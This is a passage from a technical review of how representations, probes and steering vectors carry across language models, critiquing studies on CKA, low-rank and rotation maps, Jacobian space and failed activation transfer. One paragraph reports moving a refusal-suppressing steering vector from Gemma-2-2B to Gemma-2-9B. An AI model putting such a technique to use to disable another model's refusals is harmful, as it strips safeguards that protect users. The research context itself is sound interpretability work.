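Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose a reason such maps should exist. Suppose models that share a tokenizer and training data all draw on one large space of features. If $z$ is a vector in this space, one model's activation is $Pz$ and the other's is $Qz$, where $P$ and $Q$ are matrices that reduce $z$ to each model's width. The matrix $QP^+$, where $P^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, then maps the first activation to the second. The map is exact for every $z$ only if $Q$ also discards everything that $P$ discards, which is a strong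 requirement when the first model is narrower.

Their first test compares the sparse autoencoders of Gemma-2-2B and 9B, each with 16,384 feature directions. They used least squares to predict the 2B directions from the 9B directions and found an error (the square root of the summed squared errors) of about 114. Random matrices had a much larger error, which they took as strong evidence for a linear relation. However, if every direction has length one, as is usual in sparse autoencoders, the 2B directions have a total squared length of 16,384. Even if the two sets of directions were unrelated, least squares with 3,584 inputs would explain about 3,584 of this total and leave an error of $\sqrt{16384-3584}\approx113$. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. The test also pairs the first feature of one autoencoder with the first of the other, and so on,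 although nothing makes separately trained autoencoders list their features in the same order.

Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens to fit a map from the 2B model to the 9B model, then used the map to transfer a vector that suppresses refusals. The transferred vector's effect on the 9B model resembled that of the 9B model's own vector over a range of strengths, with 15 responses at each.

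Bello and colleagues also used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's stated attitudes. The scores under the transferred vector and under the 9B model's own vector had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.98. These correlations are hard to interpret because they compare raw scores rather than changes from the unsteered model, so two vectors that had no effect would have a correlation of 1. They also add the map's constant vector to each steering vector, although it should cancel, so all their transferred vectors share a component unrelated to the behaviour.

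They tested maps only from small to large, so the comparison of the two directions comes only from Chen and colleagues' three pairs. Mapping down, from the larger model to the smaller, did better on both the losses and the language vectors. The Greek vector kept 56% of its effect when mapped down and 5% when mapped up. But both measures depend on the model that receives the activation or vector, and larger models might simply be harder to steer with an imprecise vector.

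### How many directions a concept needs

The forum study of six small language models, introduced earlier for its low-rank maps, is the only one of these experiments to compare carried probes within and between families with the same method. Its author, who had been in the field for about four weeks and worked alone, first computed debiased CKA at nine depths in each model, on 10,000 texts:

| Pair | Highest CKA | Mean CKA |
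|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Pythia-1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Pythia-2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |

The scores between families are low but not due to chance, since none of 500 random pairings of the texts scored as high. The 0.914 for the two Llama models comes from their first layers, where activations encode little more than the current token, and the models share a tokenizer. The mean of 0.605 is a fairer measure, but even that may be unusually high for models in the same family, because Meta made both by pruning the larger Llama-3.1-8B. They may have kept similar coordinates from it, as the chat models in Tsatsos's experiment did from their base models.

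The author then fitted maps of different ranks on the same kind of general text and tested fixed probes on the mapped activations. Between the two Llama models, a probe that separates sports news from other news was near chance at rank 4 and barely better at rank 32. At rank 128 it reached 97% accuracy, compared with 98.6% for the target model's own probe. A sentiment probe stayed near chance up to rank 16 and reached about 75% at rank 256, compared with 86.2% for the target's own probe. If the scores are normally distributed and the thresholds are well placed, the topic probe kept about 86% of $d'$ at rank 128 and the sentiment probe about 62% at rank 256.

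The reason lies in which directions a low-rank map keeps. Let $M$ be the full least-squares matrix, and let the columns of $U_k$ be the $k$ directions along which its predictions vary most on the fitting text. The rank-$k$ map with the smallest squared error is $U_kU_k^\top M$. A probe with weights $w$ then gives the score

$$w^\top U_kU_k^\top Mx=(U_kU_k^\top w)^\top Mx ,$$

so it works only with the part of $w$ that lies in the first $k$ directions. Suppose the weights of a topic probe are spread evenly over directions 33 to 128. A map of rank 32 then carries nothing the probe can use, and a map of rank 128 carries everything.

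The sports probe needs more than 32 directions because general text varies more in other ways than in whether it is about sport. The concept itself may take up only one direction. A rank-one map whose output lies along $w$ would preserve the probe's scores perfectly, but building it would require knowing the probe. The rank needed to preserve a concept depends on the fitting text as well as the models, and a map fitted on news would probably preserve the sports direction at a much lower rank.

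Predicting the next token needs many more directions than one concept does, because it draws on far more of the activation. For maps between the Llama models, accuracy rose from 19.1% at rank 4 to 35.4% at rank 32, 47.7% at rank 128 and 51.2% at rank 256. The full-rank map reached 58.9%, compared with 63.4% for the target's own probe.

### A weak result between families

The forum study tested only one pair of models from different families, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. With maps fitted on general text, probes carried from one model to the other had an accuracy of 0.713 for topic and 0.636 for toxicity, but stayed at chance for sentiment. Raising the rank did not help with toxicity or sentiment. The author concluded that transfer between families is far from useful in practice.

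One reason to doubt this conclusion is that maps fitted on the tasks' own texts did even worse, with accuracies of 0.502 for topic and 0.589 for toxicity. Topic should be one of the main ways activations vary across a collection of news items, so an adequate fit would almost certainly capture it. The low topic accuracy therefore suggests a problem with the fitting procedure.

In the next-token test, the two models' labels also evidently did not match. On 500 common tokens that both vocabularies contain, Gemma's own probe was right 66.8% of the time and Qwen's 75.3%. If the probes had been tested on the same texts with the same labels, both would have been right on at least $66.8+75.3-100=42.1\%$ of the texts, and so would have agreed at least that often. The study reports only 10.3% agreement between the models and treats it as the ceiling for the map, which reached 4.9%.

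### Why larger models did better

Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance AUROC between families. With the best threshold, their AUROC of about 0.87 to 0.94 would correspond to an accuracy of roughly 79 to 86%, well above the forum study's results. The two experiments differ in many ways at once:

| | Forum study | Sadeghi and Becker |
|---|---|---|
| Models between families | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters |
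| Relative depth of layers | 0.69 and 0.82, chosen by CKA | about 0.44 |
| Texts for fitting | 10,000 | 12,800 |
| Ridge penalty | no tuning described | tuned on 3,200 further texts |
| Token | not specified | last token of the text |
| Score | accuracy | AUROC |

The choice of metric could account for a good part of the gap, because a map that shifts every probe score by the same amount can lower accuracy but doesn't change AUROC. Suppose the class means are 3 apart, the spread within each class is 1 and the threshold is halfway between the means. Accuracy is then 93%. If the map shifts every score up by 3, accuracy drops to 53%, but AUROC stays at 0.983. A sentiment probe with accuracy "at chance" may still rank the reviews well, and computing AUROC from the existing scores would show whether it does.

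Sample size is a weaker explanation, because Sadeghi and Becker got better results with less data relative to the number of inputs. Under the same assumptions as before, an unpenalised map with 2,304 inputs and 3.5 million weights, fitted to 10,000 texts, would have about 30% more squared error on new texts than the best possible linear map. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, which they used with 4,096 inputs and 12,800 texts, the figure would be 47%.

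They did tune their penalty, and how well they tuned it may matter more. Poor tuning would do the most harm with few texts, so it could explain why the maps fitted on the tasks' own texts failed. But the same procedure worked between the Llama models, though their activations are probably much easier to predict from each other.

Mismatched token positions are a serious candidate explanation because they affect only pairs with different tokenizers. Cutting long texts after a fixed number of tokens would put the last token at different places in the text for Gemma and Qwen. The map would then have to predict one model's activation from the other's activation for a different passage. This would lower both CKA and the fit, and it could also explain the 10.3% agreement. The two Llama models would be unaffected because they split text identically. However, mismatched positions would not explain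 why the maps fitted on short news items failed, since those texts don't need to be cut.

Token position can matter within a family too. When Chen and colleagues moved steering vectors between the instruction-tuned Gemma models, the results were much weaker than for languages. They suspect this is because they computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, right after special formatting tokens that never occur in the web text used to fit the maps.

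There is little direct evidence on how model size affects the similarity of representations. Probes transfer successfully between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, so small models can have closely related linear readouts, at least within a family. The map from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-2 described earlier had an R² of 0.437, which suggests that small models from different families also have more than a little in common. A proper test of the effect of size would use the same probes, texts and fitting procedure on several model sizes from each family.

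### How much the choice of layers matters

The forum study paired layer 18 of 26 in Gemma with layer 23 of 28 in Qwen because that pair had the highest CKA. Matching by relative depth would have paired Gemma's layer 18 with Qwen's layer 19. Sudakov and colleagues tested several ways of matching layers on 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Their own method, MATCHA, builds each target layer from a weighted mixture of all the source layers. If $h_j$ is the source activation at layer $j$, the prediction for target layer $\ell$ is

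$$\hat y_\ell=z_\ell+F(z_\ell),\qquad z_\ell=W\sum_j a_{\ell j}(x)\,h_j ,$$

where the weights $a_{\ell j}(x)$ add up to one for each target layer, $W$ is a matrix shared by all layers, and $F$ is a small neural network. The map is not linear, because the weights depend on the text $x$ and $F$ is nonlinear. Bello and colleagues had suggested a linear version, with a separate matrix for every pair of layers, but did not train it because of the cost.

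Sudakov and colleagues fitted the maps on the last tokens of about 1,000 prompts. They then applied the target model's probes for detecting wrong answers to trivia questions to mapped activations from the source model. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method | Equal depth | Deeper source | Shallower source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, layers matched by relative depth | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
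| MATCHA's feature map, layers matched by relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| MATCHA's feature map, layers weighted by CKA | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

Learning the layer weights raises AUROC by 0.004 to 0.037 compared with matching layers by relative depth. Replacing separate linear regressions with MATCHA's feature map, with layers matched in the same way, raises it by 0.049 to 0.063. The method of fitting the map therefore mattered more here than learning the layer weights. A likely reason is that each regression had only about 1,000 texts for at least 1,536 input dimensions, while MATCHA trains one matrix on the activations of all layers together. The nonlinear part of MATCHA's map may also have helped.

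Weighting layers by CKA did worst, but this is weak evidence against the forum study's choice. Sudakov and colleagues turn the CKA scores into weights with a softmax. CKA lies between 0 and 1, so if the scores aren't rescaled first, the best layer can get at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst, and none of the 28 source layers can get more than about 9% of the total. The method would then be close to averaging all the layers, whereas the forum study used only the single best pair.

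The learned weights mostly follow relative depth, but each target layer draws on several neighbouring source layers, and keeping only the most heavily weighted one made the predictions clearly worse. A map between layers that are mismatched by a few positions may therefore still work, but less well. MATCHA's advantage over matching by relative depth was largest between families, where it is harder to guess which layers correspond.

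The AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69 is low compared with Sadeghi and Becker's results, but the comparison of methods doesn't include a probe trained on the source model itself, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the map. Wrong answers may simply be hard to detect at the last token of the question. The columns sort model pairs by number of layers, not by model size. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has only 28, so a map from the 3B to the 7B model counts as having a deeper source.

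Model pairs that included Gemma-2-2B consistently aligned worst, and their layers corresponded less clearly. The forum study's only test of transferring probes between families involved this model, so another pair might have done better. Sadeghi and Becker's probes worked well when carried into and out of Gemma-3-12B, so the obstacle is not the Gemma family as a whole.

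## Are models rotations of one another?

Most of the maps between model families described so far could stretch some directions and shrink others. Some researchers make the stronger claim that separately trained models hold the same representation in different coordinates, so a rotation (perhaps with a reflection and a change of overall scale) turns one into the other. Angles and nearest neighbours would then match exactly. For raw activations from different families, the best evidence is that a rotation explains about half as much variance as an unconstrained linear map. But for vectors that describe how activations affect a model's output, a rotation does almost as well as an unconstrained map.

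### A proof for linear networks

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove the claim for a simplified network, which multiplies its input by a series of trainable matrices placed between two fixed ones. Two such networks may differ in width and depth, and each may receive the data in its own linearly transformed version. After training by stochastic gradient descent, any layer of one and any layer of the other satisfy

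$$c\,h_A(x_1)\cdot h_A(x_2)=h_B(x_1)\cdot h_B(x_2)$$

for every pair of inputs and some constant $c$. If all dot products match in this way, the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a scale.

Most solutions with the lowest error lack this property because the next layer can undo any invertible change to a layer's activations, as in the linear autoencoders discussed earlier. Ziyin and Chuang show that the randomness of the training steps acts like a small penalty on the size of the gradients, and that only solutions with this property minimise the penalty.

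The proof requires linear layers and prediction errors that are unrelated to the input. Language models have nonlinear layers, and their prediction errors depend on the input because some texts are much harder to predict than others. Ziyin and Chuang call the alignment between real models "rather weak empirically".

### What a rotation costs in fit

Suppose two models encode the same uncorrelated features, and feature $i$ has standard deviation $a_i$ in model A and $b_i$ in model B. A linear map that multiplies each feature by $b_i/a_i$ is exact. The best rotation, even with a free overall scale, reaches only

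$$R^2=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i b_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}.$$

With standard deviations of 3 and 1 in A and 1 and 3 in B, this is $36/100=0.36$. A probe that uses only one feature still carries over perfectly, because the rotation keeps the features separate.

Real models can differ by more than this. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* reports participation ratios of only 1.02 to 1.09 in the middle layers of Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 41 to 113 across the layers of Pythia. Suppose one model has 98% of its variance in a single feature and the rest spread evenly over 40 others, while a second has its variance spread evenly over the same 41. An unconstrained map between them has an R² of 1, but the best rotation has an R² of 0.09.

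A rotation also fits poorly when each model has directions of its own. Suppose all directions have the same variance and the models share 46% of them. An unconstrained map copies the shared directions and predicts the mean for the others, so its R² is 0.46. A rotation between equal widths can't drop any directions, so A's private ones add noise to the predictions. Its R² with the best overall scale is $0.46^2=0.21$, even though the models encode the shared directions identically. A low R² for a rotation therefore doesn't by itself show that two models weight their shared features differently.

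Requiring the map to be a rotation can help when there is little data. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fits maps between languages within a single model, using fewer texts than the activation has entries. A ridge map sends directions absent from those texts to zero, while a rotation keeps them, though the texts don't determine where they should go. The ridge map scored 0.786, below the 0.820 for activations with no map. The lost directions held at most 1.7% of the activations, so most of the drop probably came from the ridge map stretching the other directions.

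### Raw activations from six model families

*Linear operators between language model families* reports the most direct test in raw activations, a test of Ziyin and Chuang's theorem on Mistral, Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-2. An orthogonal map explained 0.22 of the variance, while an unconstrained linear map explained 0.46. The author concludes that the models are not rotations of one another.

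That is a reasonable conclusion about the activations as a whole. But these figures are almost the same as in the example where two models share 46% of their directions without any stretching, so the models could still be close to rotations of each other within the directions they share. A map that can drop directions but can't stretch the rest would help separate the two explanations. The repository's description doesn't include such a map or say whether the orthogonal map could change the overall scale.

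Other results in the repository also count against a simple rotation. If two models were exact rotations of each other, a linear map would work equally well in both directions. But the map from Mistral-7B to Qwen2.5-1.5B has an R² of 0.538, and the reverse map only 0.286. Qwen's smaller width probably explains little of this difference. An exact rotation would also work for any kind of text, but the R² of the repository's maps falls from 0.44 on web text to 0.17 on code.

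The controls with random weights show that the unconstrained maps depend on what the models learned. R² ranged from 0.137 to 0.776 for trained pairs, compared with 0.035 to 0.176 in one set of controls and −0.005 to 0.008 in another. According to the description, the source had random weights in both sets, but the file names suggest that in one set it was the target instead.

The repository's most striking result concerns an induction head, a part of a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The author used a linear map to predict the output of one such head in GPT-2 from Qwen's activations, then replaced the real output with the prediction. This restored 98.1% of the head's effect, compared with 8.8% for a control with random weights. One head in GPT-2 can write to only 64 of the 768 dimensions, so the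 map could fit poorly elsewhere and still produce this result. The result supports a linear correspondence for one function, but it doesn't test whether the models are rotations of one another.

It is hard to know how far to trust these numbers. The repository, AlexWortega's *bertingpt* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, links only to Ziyin and Chuang's theoretical paper, and there seems to be no paper about the experiments. The repository has no discussions, and so no sign of outside checking. The code and fitted maps are public, so others could replicate the experiments. However, the description gives two values for the map from GPT-2 to Qwen, 0.446 and 0.466, and its author has no explanation for the very high R² between Mistral and Pythia (0.692 and 0.776). The gap between 0.22 and 0.46 is large enough to take seriously, but small differences between pairs are not.

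### Vectors defined by their effect on the output

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow compare models by how changes in their activations affect the words they predict. They construct one vector per word at a chosen layer $\ell$:

1. At the last layer, the model scores each word $t$ by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector $u_t$, after dividing the activation by its overall size. The vectors $u_t$ come from the rows of the model's unembedding matrix.
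2. A small change in an activation at layer $\ell$ changes the final activations at that token and at later ones. The derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian. Murphy and Brostow add up these effects and average them over tokens and 256 passages from Wikipedia to get a single matrix $J_\ell$.
3. They then compute $v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t$. To a first approximation, adding a small vector $\delta$ to the activations changes the score of word $t$ by an amount proportional to $v_t\cdot\delta$.

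A push of a given length at layer $\ell$ raises the score of word $t$ most, on average, when it is in the direction of $v_t$. The set of vectors $v_t$ is the model's Jacobian space, or J-space.

One study tested 56 ordered pairs made from 17 language models in five families. For each pair, it centred the vectors and fitted a rotation on 6,000 words. It then mapped the first model's vectors for 300 other words, added each mapped vector to the second model's activations and recorded the change in that model's predictions. At 87% of each model's depth, the rotation matched or beat ridge regression in 49 of the 56 pairs, measured by how often the intended word became the top candidate.

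This measure is close to its maximum, so it can't distinguish the maps well. The rotation succeeded for 96.9 to 99.5% of words, depending on model size, and raised the intended word's log-probability by 17.6 on average, the same as ridge. The effects on other words are more informative. A mapped vector for "dog" should raise the log-probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", and by about as much as the target model's own vector does. Murphy and Brostow therefore compare the two vectors' effects on 2,499 other words. The table gives the rank correlations.

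| Map | 53% depth | 87% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation between J-spaces | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after rescaling each model's directions | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge between J-spaces | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Ridge between unembedding rows | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Ridge scores higher on this measure, but the rotation gets about 92% of its score. The map in the second row accounts for most of the difference. It rescales A's directions to roughly equal variance, rotates them, and then gives them B's variances. It can stretch directions, but only by amounts computed from each model separately. Most of ridge's advantage therefore comes from differences in how much variance the same directions have in each model.

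The last row of the table uses a simpler method. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a least-squares map between the unembedding rows of two models and used it to move steering vectors within the Llama-3 and GPT-2 families. Unembedding rows describe only the last step of the computation, so they should be a poorer guide to earlier layers. Murphy and Brostow confirmed this in a separate test of 20 pairs of larger models. At 20 to 33% depth, ridge maps scored 0.44 to 0.48 between unembedding rows and 0.85 to 0.86 between J-spaces.

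Even in J-space, the models are only approximately rotations of each other. On the words used for fitting, the best rotation in late layers had an average Procrustes similarity of 0.77, where 1 is an exact match. The square of this similarity is the share of variance that a rotation with a free scale explains, which is about 59%. With randomly paired words, the similarity was 0.40, or 16% of the variance.

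A rotation can also reach a high share of ridge's performance when neither map works well. Between language models and image classifiers trained without text, rotations achieved 84 to 85% of ridge's steering effect, but both maps achieved only 20 to 27% of the effect of the target model's own vectors.

### Why a model's angles are not arbitrary

Comparing angles between models is meaningful only if the angles within each model are meaningful. In a purely linear network they aren't, because a later layer can undo any stretch. But most language models divide each activation by its overall size before a layer uses it. Murphy and Brostow prove that a later matrix can then undo only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale.

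For example, suppose we double the first entry of every activation. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ become $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$. Dividing each by its length gives $(1,0)$ and $(0.89,0.45)$. If the next layer halves the first entry to undo the stretch, the results are $(0.5,0)$ and $(0.45,0.45)$, with lengths of 0.5 and 0.63. Without the stretch, both would have length 1. No single matrix can correct these errors for all activations, because the size of the error depends on the activation's direction.

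This argument applies to each model separately, so it doesn't explain why two models should agree. Murphy and Brostow suggest that models learn the same relations between concepts because they learn about the same world, but they haven't tested this explanation. They trained small image classifiers without the usual normalisation, and rotations worked at least about as well, relative to ridge, as they had with it. But their replacement for normalisation also prevents arbitrary stretching, so this experiment couldn't isolate the cause.

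### How both results can hold

R² in raw activations weights all variance equally, whether or not it affects the output. In the earlier example, two networks share a low-variance concept but each has a private high-variance direction, so the best linear map has an R² of only 0.1. Now suppose one unit of the concept changes the word scores by about 1, while one unit of the private direction changes them by 0.01. In J-space, a unit of the private direction then has about a ten-thousandth of the squared length of a unit of the concept, so a rotation fits almost perfectly.

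In late layers, 7 of the 17 models that Murphy and Brostow tested had an activation coordinate that dominated one of the main directions and had more than ten times the median variance. In J-space, only two models had such a coordinate, both from the Gemma-3 family.

The choice of coordinates can't be the whole explanation, because rotations fitted to activations also transferred steering vectors well, scoring 0.81 for side effects compared with 0.89 for ridge. Murphy and Brostow averaged the activations over many texts ending in the same word, which removes most of the variation due to context, and scored the maps by their effect on predictions. The repository instead fitted maps to the activations of individual tokens, subtracted what the current token alone could predict, and scored the remaining variance. Its figures therefore describe the context-dependent part of the activations, where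 the models have more room to differ.

Word vectors may also be an easy case. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on the averaged activations for 6,000 words and used it to transfer vectors for seven personality traits between instruction-tuned models. The transferred vectors had, on average, 57% of the effect of the target model's own vectors (confidence interval 38 to 78%). Sadeghi and Becker's orthogonal maps, fitted on Wikipedia sentences, did nearly as well as ridge regression for most probes. So a rotation can be good enough for many purposes even when it leaves much of the activation variance unexplained.

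### Models that differ only in their random seed

A rotation should be most likely to map one model's representations onto another's when the models share an architecture, width and training data. McCann (2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds, and on toy models with 104,000 parameters, and reported the results in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* and a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. He trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy and applied it to the activations of another. From the second block onward, it reconstructed them less accurately than always predicting the mean would. After he rotated the second copy's activations into the first copy's coordinates, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance in the Pythia models, close to its performance on the copy it was trained on.

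This result comes from small models, and McCann says nobody has tested it on models with ten billion parameters or more. It is also weaker evidence for shared features than it seems, because in a control the autoencoder explained 94 to 98% of the variance of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction therefore shows that the rotation aligned the main directions of variation, but not necessarily the individual features.

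Another of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with his explanation. He found that the feature directions of two copies' autoencoders already matched before any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in Pythia. Yet he also reports that the rotations between copies look uniformly random. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave matching features nearly perpendicular, and even the best match among thousands of unrelated directions would usually have a cosine of only about 0.2. This could happen if the autoencoders all started from the same random weights and their feature directions changed little during training, in which case the high cosine would not be evidence about the models.

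The rotation's apparent randomness isn't evidence of shared features either. Where activations vary very little, noise largely determines the fitted rotation, so even a poor correspondence could produce a random-looking matrix. It is also unclear how well the rotation transfers steering vectors. The paper's abstract lists them among the things that transfer, but the post lists the improvement as a prediction.

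McCann also compared an early and a final checkpoint of one Pythia model at a single layer. The final checkpoint's autoencoder explained 0.91 of the variance in its own activations. Between the two checkpoints, the explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. A rotation corrects most of the mismatch, but the two checkpoints still differ by more than a rotation.

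## High cosine, failed transfer

The maps between the three language model families fitted poorly, yet the probes carried through them worked. In two studies from 2026, the maps fitted well but transferred poorly. One map reached a cosine of 0.97, but the receiving model could not compute with the mapped activations. In the other study, the cosines were at least 0.98, but probes carried through the maps lost at least a third of their accuracy above chance.

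### Replacing a model's activations with mapped ones

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tested whether one model could pass its intermediate reasoning directly to another. Pythia-160M was the sender and Pythia-410M was the receiver. Both processed the same prompts, each containing a passage and a question that requires combining several facts. Zhang and Xin scaled each activation vector to unit length and fitted a linear map from the sender's activations to the receiver's, two thirds of the way through each model. On these normalised activations, the map's predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the receiver's activations and an R² of 0.883.

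They then inserted the mapped activations into the receiver while it answered 396 questions. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word or phrase anywhere.

| Inserted into the receiver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Mapped activations instead of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, stretched to the right length | 0.8% |
| A blend with a weight of 0.30 on the mapped activations | 4.9% |
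| A small dose of mapped activations, added to its own | 9.3% |
| Its own activations (self-injection) | 8.8% |
| Random vectors of the right length | 0.0% |
| Mapped activations from a different question (shuffled) | 0.5% |
| Zeros | 0.3% |

Replacing the receiver's activations with the mapped vectors reduced the number of correct answers from 35 to about one. The mapped vectors had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own, but correcting their length raised the number of correct answers only to three.

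Self-injection changed nothing, so the code that inserts the vectors did not cause the damage. The random vectors show that the right length is not enough. Zeros did as well as the uncorrected mapped activations, which is unsurprising because a vector of length 0.85 is tiny compared with the later layers' usual inputs.

The shuffled control uses mapped activations from another question whose prompt has the same length. The matched activations did about as badly as the shuffled ones, with a difference of only one or two questions, so there is no good evidence that the receiver used anything specific to the question. Zhang and Xin nevertheless take the control's failure as a sign that the match between activation and question matters. All these results are so close to zero that a finer measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, would have been more informative.

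The small dose raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.3. The dose was probably too small to test anything. Zhang and Xin multiplied the mapped vectors by 0.01 before adding them, which made the dose 1% of the activation if they had already scaled the vectors to the receiver's length, or about one part in 8,000 if they had not.

The receiver could barely do the task. It never gave just the correct answer, and its accuracy was only 8.3% when the sender passed on its information as text instead. Many of the 35 correct answers may be accidents. Zhang and Xin audited 65 answers that a looser rule had counted as correct and found only five real ones, all from the text condition. Another 31 contained the right letters only as part of something else, and the remaining 29 mentioned the right phrase by chance. The rule used in the table excludes the 31 but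 still counts the 29. The drop from 8.8% to 0.3% may therefore show mainly that the receiver stopped writing about the passage, not that it lost an ability to reason. Zhang and Xin also stress that they tested only one pair of models, one layer and one kind of task.

### Does a shared mean explain the cosine?

The two scores do not match if both are computed after subtracting the mean, since the square root of 0.883 is only 0.940. A shared mean could explain the gap, but this is an inference because Zhang and Xin don't report how large the mean is.

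The true vectors have length one, so predictions of length $r$ with cosine $c$ have a squared error of $E=1+r^2-2rc$. If the mean accounts for a share $s$ of the squared length, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{E}{1-s}.$$

With the reported length of 0.85, $E$ is 0.068 and $s$ is 0.42. An unpenalised least-squares map would produce vectors about 0.97 long, giving an $E$ of 0.052 and an $s$ of 0.55. The scores are therefore consistent with a mean that accounts for roughly half the squared length. Always predicting that mean would give a cosine of 0.65 to 0.74, slightly below the 0.78 estimated earlier for GPT-2's early and middle layers.

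The gap could also arise because some software computes R² for each entry separately and averages the results, which can make R² lower than the squared cosine even without a shared mean.

A shared mean cannot explain why the receiver failed. R² excludes the mean, and the map's R² of 0.883 is far higher than any that Sadeghi and Becker reported for maps whose probes worked.

### How a small error can do large damage

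A cosine of 0.974 corresponds to an angle of 13°, so after the length correction, the typical error is about 23% as long as the activation itself. It is about a third as large as the typical variation between activations, which is the square root of the unexplained fraction of variance, 0.117.

Later layers can amplify such an error. Suppose the true activation is $(10,\,0.5)$ and the map predicts $(10,\,-0.5)$. The cosine is 0.995. If a later layer multiplies the second entry by 100, it computes −50 where it should compute 50. The error would not affect a probe on the first entry, but the rest of the model depends on many directions, and an error along any of them can matter. Zhang and Xin also replaced the activations of the whole prompt, so every word the receiver generated depended on many slightly wrong vectors.

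Replacing the first token's activation may have been particularly harmful. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that doing so ruined everything the model generated afterwards. In many models this token has a massive activation, which later tokens rely on. A map fitted to normalised vectors contains no information about their original lengths, so if Zhang and Xin rescaled all vectors to a common length, they would have removed the first token's unusually large magnitude.

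The Pythia experiment doesn't directly support any of these explanations. One could test the receiver's tolerance by rotating its own activations by 13° in random directions. If its answers didn't change, the map's errors would have to lie in unusually harmful directions. The random control in the table doesn't test this because it replaces the whole activation.

A better procedure might have done less damage. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to activations with their original lengths, and when they fed mapped activations from Pythia-70M into Pythia-160M, the loss rose by 27%, a large increase but not a collapse. But next-token loss is a less strict measure than question answering, and a model whose loss rises that much might also fail Zhang and Xin's test.

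*Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) describes a related failure for weights. Activations of Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-410M align well, with a ridge R² of 0.84, but projecting the larger model's weight matrices down to the smaller size produces a model that no longer works. The two models' weights align only weakly, so similar activations evidently do not require similar weights.

### A probe for important reasoning steps

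Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. They removed steps from these chains while checking that the model still reached the correct answer in at least four of five attempts. They labelled the steps that survived this pruning as important and the steps with little influence on the answer as removable, then trained probes to tell the two apart from a model's activations. Their standard probe, a small neural network with 128 hidden units, reached 80 to 83% accuracy on one dataset. Linear probes did nearly as well, with 73 to 78%.

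To test whether different models encode importance in the same way, they fitted a linear map between each pair of models' second-to-last-layer activations, averaged over each step. The maps reached an average cosine of at least 0.98 on held-out steps. The next table shows how accurate the target model's probe is on activations mapped from the source model, for the HARP mathematics dataset. The diagonal shows each probe's accuracy on its own model's activations. Guessing gives 50%.

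| Source | GPT-OSS-20B probe | DeepSeek-1.5B probe | DeepSeek-7B probe | DeepSeek-14B probe | OLMo-3-7B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3% | 58.5% | 61.6% | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 50.1% | 78.2% | 68.7% | 68.7% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 53.0% | 67.8% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-14B | 55.2% | 68.8% | 68.3% | 81.3% | 60.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 50.3% | 64.1% | 66.4% | 66.5% | 76.6% |

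The average is 68% between DeepSeek models and 59% between families. On a second dataset, MATH-500, the averages are 67% and 57%. GPT-OSS's probe is about as accurate as guessing on every other model's activations. The three DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, so their higher average may come from that shared training.

The same steps matter in both models. When Nikankin and colleagues trained a new probe on one model's activations to predict another model's labels, it was as accurate as a probe on the other model's own activations. Each model therefore contains the information. They suggest that the models may represent it differently or, alternatively, that the map may, despite its high cosine, fail to recover the subspace the probe uses.

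We can't tell from the cosine which of these explanations is right. If always predicting the mean gave a cosine of 0.96, a cosine of 0.98 would correspond to an R² of only about 0.5. The small part that the map fails to predict can also contain all the information about a concept. In the earlier example of two networks that share only their large direction, the cosine is 0.95 but the carried probe performs at chance.

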